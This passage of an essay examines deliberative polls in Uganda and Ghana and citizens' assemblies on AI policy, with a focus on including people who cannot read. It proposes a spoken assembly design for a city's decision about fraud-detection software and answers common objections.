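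They then chose 40 members through a lottery weighted by age, sex, education and political views, which brought the share with higher education down to 37.5%. But the lottery could only pick people who had read the letter and filled in the questionnaire, so, as with online panels, a quota for education can hide a shortage of weak readers.

The shortage of weak readers could be large. Suppose 260 of every 1,000 people organisers write to have low literacy. Of the stronger readers, 12% reply, and a quarter of those volunteer. If weak readers are half as likely to reply, and half as likely to volunteer after replying, every 1,000 letters will produce about 22 volunteers who are stronger readers and 2 who are weak ones. An assembly of 40 drawn at random from the volunteers would then have about 3 weak readers, instead of the 10 that would match their share of the people invited.

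### Deliberative polls in Uganda and Ghana

In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, brief them, bring them together to discuss an issue and then survey them again. *Applying Deliberative Democracy in Africa* (Fishkin, Mayega and colleagues, 2017) describes two such polls from 2014 in Bududa and Butaleja, rural districts of Uganda where floods and rock slides regularly force people from their homes. Most participants were farmers, and about two thirds had no more than primary schooling.

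The organisers removed reading from every stage. Interviewers visited randomly chosen households, picked one person in each at random and asked the survey questions aloud, which took 35 to 40 minutes. Films replaced the usual briefing booklet. Participants discussed 36 policy options in small groups over two days, with moderators trained to draw out minority opinions and keep their own to themselves. Afterwards each person answered the same questions in another private interview.

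Few people refused, partly because local leaders supported the polls and participants received a small payment. The samples still had too many men, who made up 59% of participants in Bududa and 66% in Butaleja. Interviewers had to choose from a list of household members given by the first person they met, and some women may have been left off it.

In January 2015 a similar poll took place in Tamale, a fast-growing city in northern Ghana that was short of clean water and toilets. Of the 243 people interviewed, 208 completed both days (Chirawurah, Fishkin and colleagues, 2019, *Deliberation for Development*). More than a quarter had never been to school and about a third could not read (Kaiping Chen, 2020, *How deliberative designs empower citizens’ voices*).

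A committee of 11 people from local government, charities and universities prepared the Tamale briefing film. Its speakers included a water seller, a toilet attendant, a market trader and a nurse, as well as officials and professors. The narrator ended with arguments for and against some of the proposals. Participants then split into 15 groups, moderated by graduate students who spoke the local language and called people "brother" or "sister", as neighbours there do. Each group agreed on questions for a panel of experts.

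| | Bududa | Butaleja | Tamale |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who completed both days | 201 | 217 | 208 |
| Response rate | 91% | 89% | 85% |
| Never went to school | 10% | 8% | 28% |
| Proposals whose ratings changed significantly | 11 of 36 | 11 of 36 | 28 of 40 |
| Group opinions that moved towards the more educated members' starting view | 24% | 42% | 54% |

#### What changed

Some of the changes in Butaleja suggest that people thought about practical details. The share who considered text-message flood warnings important fell from 60% to 42%, while support for sirens rose from 79% to 92%. Fishkin and colleagues think people concluded that unreliable electricity and phone coverage made sirens the safer choice. Support for making communities clear silt from the riverbeds also fell, as participants realised how much machinery the work would take.

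The shifts in Tamale are harder to interpret. People rated nearly all the proposals highly at the start, and most ratings rose further. As Chirawurah and colleagues acknowledge, the committee had picked sensible measures against urgent problems, so the arguments in favour were mostly stronger than those against. One real dilemma was whether farmers should water vegetables with waste water from toilets, which produces more food but spreads cholera. Average support for using only clean water, even if it meant fewer vegetables, rose from 9.0 to 9.5 out of 10.

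Participants in Tamale also learned some facts. Their average score on five multiple-choice questions rose from 25.1% to 37.5%. The share who knew that malaria was the deadliest of the listed diseases in Ghana went from 31% to 47%. Scores rose on all five questions, though one rise was small enough to be chance. People still got most answers wrong after two days, and hearing the same questions twice may have helped them. The study had no control group, and the researchers published only the average score, which could have risen without any gain among people who had never been to school.

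Chen looked for signs of reasoning in the transcripts and found that 90% of the 320 opinions in the two groups she coded by hand came with a reason. In another group, participants discussing loans for mothers worried that borrowers would run off with the money and suggested local savings clubs instead. But only 38 of the 422 contributions in the hand-coded groups were replies to someone else, which is less back-and-forth than the word "deliberation" suggests.

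An experiment with random assignment gives better evidence on whether discussion itself makes a difference. Grillos's *Participation improves collective decisions (when it involves deliberation)* reports one in which 570 people in Nairobi worked in groups to earn money for a shared fund. Taking part in decisions led to better results when the group deliberated. However, earning money for a fund is a much simpler problem than choosing a sanitation policy.

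#### Whether people followed the educated

People with little schooling might defer to a teacher or official at their table, so the researchers checked whether each group's average opinion moved towards the view its more educated members had held at the start. If the educated had dominated, this should have happened nearly every time. It happened about half the time in Tamale and less often in Uganda. The groups also did not consistently move towards the views of men or older people.

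These results make it unlikely that groups simply deferred to their educated members, but the test could miss smaller effects. When most ratings rise, as they did in Tamale, a group tends to move towards its educated members if they started above the average and away from them if they started below it, regardless of who persuaded whom. A respected teacher could also have swayed one table on one proposal without noticeably changing the totals.

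Group discussion can also push people towards extremes. Fishkin and colleagues cite a study in Colorado in which groups became more extreme 80% of the time in one city and 93% in another. The Ugandan groups did so 54% and 51% of the time, about what one would expect without such a tendency.

The polls are good evidence that people who cannot read can weigh technical policies that affect their daily lives. Everyone in Tamale knew about dirty water before seeing the film. A discussion of software in a benefits office would be fairly similar, because many claimants have dealt with the office. Few people have experience of how a developer tests its models for catastrophic risks, so a briefing on that would have to supply much more. No published deliberative poll on AI appears to have included a large share of people who cannot read.

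### Assemblies on AI

The Swiss assembly briefed its 40 members mainly through talks. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center explained how AI works and what resources it needs, other speakers covered policy, and members could ask questions. Before the main discussions, an exercise made members aware that some people tend to speak more than others. The assembly then narrowed eight groups of issues to five and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI for ethical compliance and a label for work made by humans.

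Weak readers would have found the later stages harder than the talks. Members settled the final wording while the organisers edited it on a large screen. Good readers can check every change this way, but slow readers may not keep up. The EPFL AI Center reports members' education but does not break down their views by education level, so it is unclear whether the less educated members wanted different things. The Center offers the proposals as a basis for further discussion, so no one is committed to adopting them.

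In the spring of 2026, an assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, considered how the county government should use AI. *Assembling in the Age of AI*, an announcement from the think tank New America, says that 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Sanford (2026), in *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy*, gives the number of participants as 29. If the difference is due to dropouts, the assembly lost more than a quarter of those selected, and it would matter whether they were the ones who found the material hardest. The county council recognised the assembly's work in July, according to Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*, but that does not mean the county will carry out the recommendations.

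More assemblies may follow. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended one on AI in its first interim report, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. It did so again in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a call for a permanent one in the United Kingdom.

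Hélène Landemore's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes an assembly that would represent all of humanity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. By UNESCO's count, roughly one adult in eight worldwide cannot read and write. A representative assembly of 1,000 people would therefore include about 125 who could not use a written briefing, and many more who would struggle with one.

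### Designing a spoken process

DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* shows organisers how to choose an issue, set a budget and act on the results. Including weak readers takes further steps. Suppose a city wants residents' advice on whether its benefits office should use software to select claims for fraud checks, and plans to invite 100 people.

1. Recruit in person. Interviewers visit randomly chosen homes, ask their questions aloud and fill quotas for education. A short, tactful reading exercise shows whether the quotas have brought in weak readers. If the group matches the OECD average, about 26 of the 100 will have low literacy. That is enough for two or three at each table, but the margin of error on their votes alone would be about 19 percentage points either way, so a city that wants to report their views separately should recruit more of them.
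2. Pay people for their time, and cover travel and childcare. The city should also make sure that the payment doesn't reduce anyone's benefits, or the people who know the system best will have a reason to stay away.
3. Make the briefing a film and have opposing experts check it. It could feature a claimant whose payments stopped by mistake, an official who uses the software, the supplier and a critic. Where the experts dispute a fact, the film should show both positions instead of cutting the subject.
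4. Put a reader at every table, and an interpreter where someone needs one. The reader reads all text aloud to the whole table, including each new draft of a recommendation, so that nobody has to admit to needing help.
5. Test understanding before the final vote. An interviewer asks each person to explain what each option would do, as in a comprehension test of a leaflet. If many people get an option wrong, the moderators explain it again. Nobody loses their vote over a wrong answer, because the test is of the briefing.
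6. Take the vote aloud and in private. At 40 minutes each, 100 interviews take about 67 hours, or a long day for ten interviewers. People may hesitate to give an unpopular answer to an interviewer's face, so the city could instead play recorded questions through headphones and let them press coloured buttons.

The cost of this is hard to estimate because the only figure Fishkin and colleagues give is the payment to participants, about $7 a day. That comes to roughly $5,900 for all 418 people in the two Ugandan polls, not counting transport, films, interviewers or moderators. Higher wages would raise the cost considerably in a rich country, and recruiting at the door costs more than posting letters.

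### Objections and replies

Very few people take part in an assembly, and everyone else still has no say. Supporters can reply that a random sample of 200 may represent the public better than thousands of volunteers who write in. This argument is weaker for small assemblies, because the margin of error on a vote is about 15 points either way with 40 members, compared with 7 points for the 208 people in Tamale. An assembly of 40 can produce good ideas and reasons, but its votes are only a rough guide to what the public would decide.

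Organisers also choose the topic, the speakers and the film, and participants who can't read depend especially on this briefing. Fishkin and colleagues discuss a study in São Tomé and Príncipe in which discussion leaders could argue for their own opinions and strongly affected the outcome. The Swiss assembly shows how hard it is to rule out such influence. The EPFL AI Center helped pay for the event and supplied a main speaker. The members' proposals included lasting funding for AI research, with EPFL as an example, and members left with a more favourable view of AI. They may have reached both conclusions on the merits, and they rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people can't judge how arguments they never heard would have affected them. Organisers could measure part of this influence by having each side make a film and randomly choosing which one each table sees first. If votes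 differ a lot between tables that saw different films first, the briefing has had too much influence.

Governments can ignore the advice. In Uganda, officials had been merging small clinics and schools into larger ones. They were receptive when they heard that residents wanted clinics and schools close to their villages. In Tamale, two successive leaders of the city assembly promised to act on the results, but Chen had no access to the city's policy documents, so could not check whether they did. A public body can make advice harder to ignore by promising in advance to answer every recommendation by a fixed date and to give reasons for any it rejects. It should give the answers aloud at a public meeting as well as in writing, so that participants who could not read the briefing can learn what happened to their recommendations.

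Finally, people who have spent days studying AI no longer resemble the public they are supposed to speak for. Chirawurah and colleagues accept this, since a deliberative poll is meant to estimate what people would think if they had a good chance to consider an issue. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that other citizens would have to defer blindly to conclusions they had no share in reaching. Her objection is strong when an assembly makes binding decisions and weaker when it only advises. The city could also broadcast the briefing film with short recordings of participants explaining why they did or didn't change their minds, so that residents could judge the arguments for themselves before the council votes.
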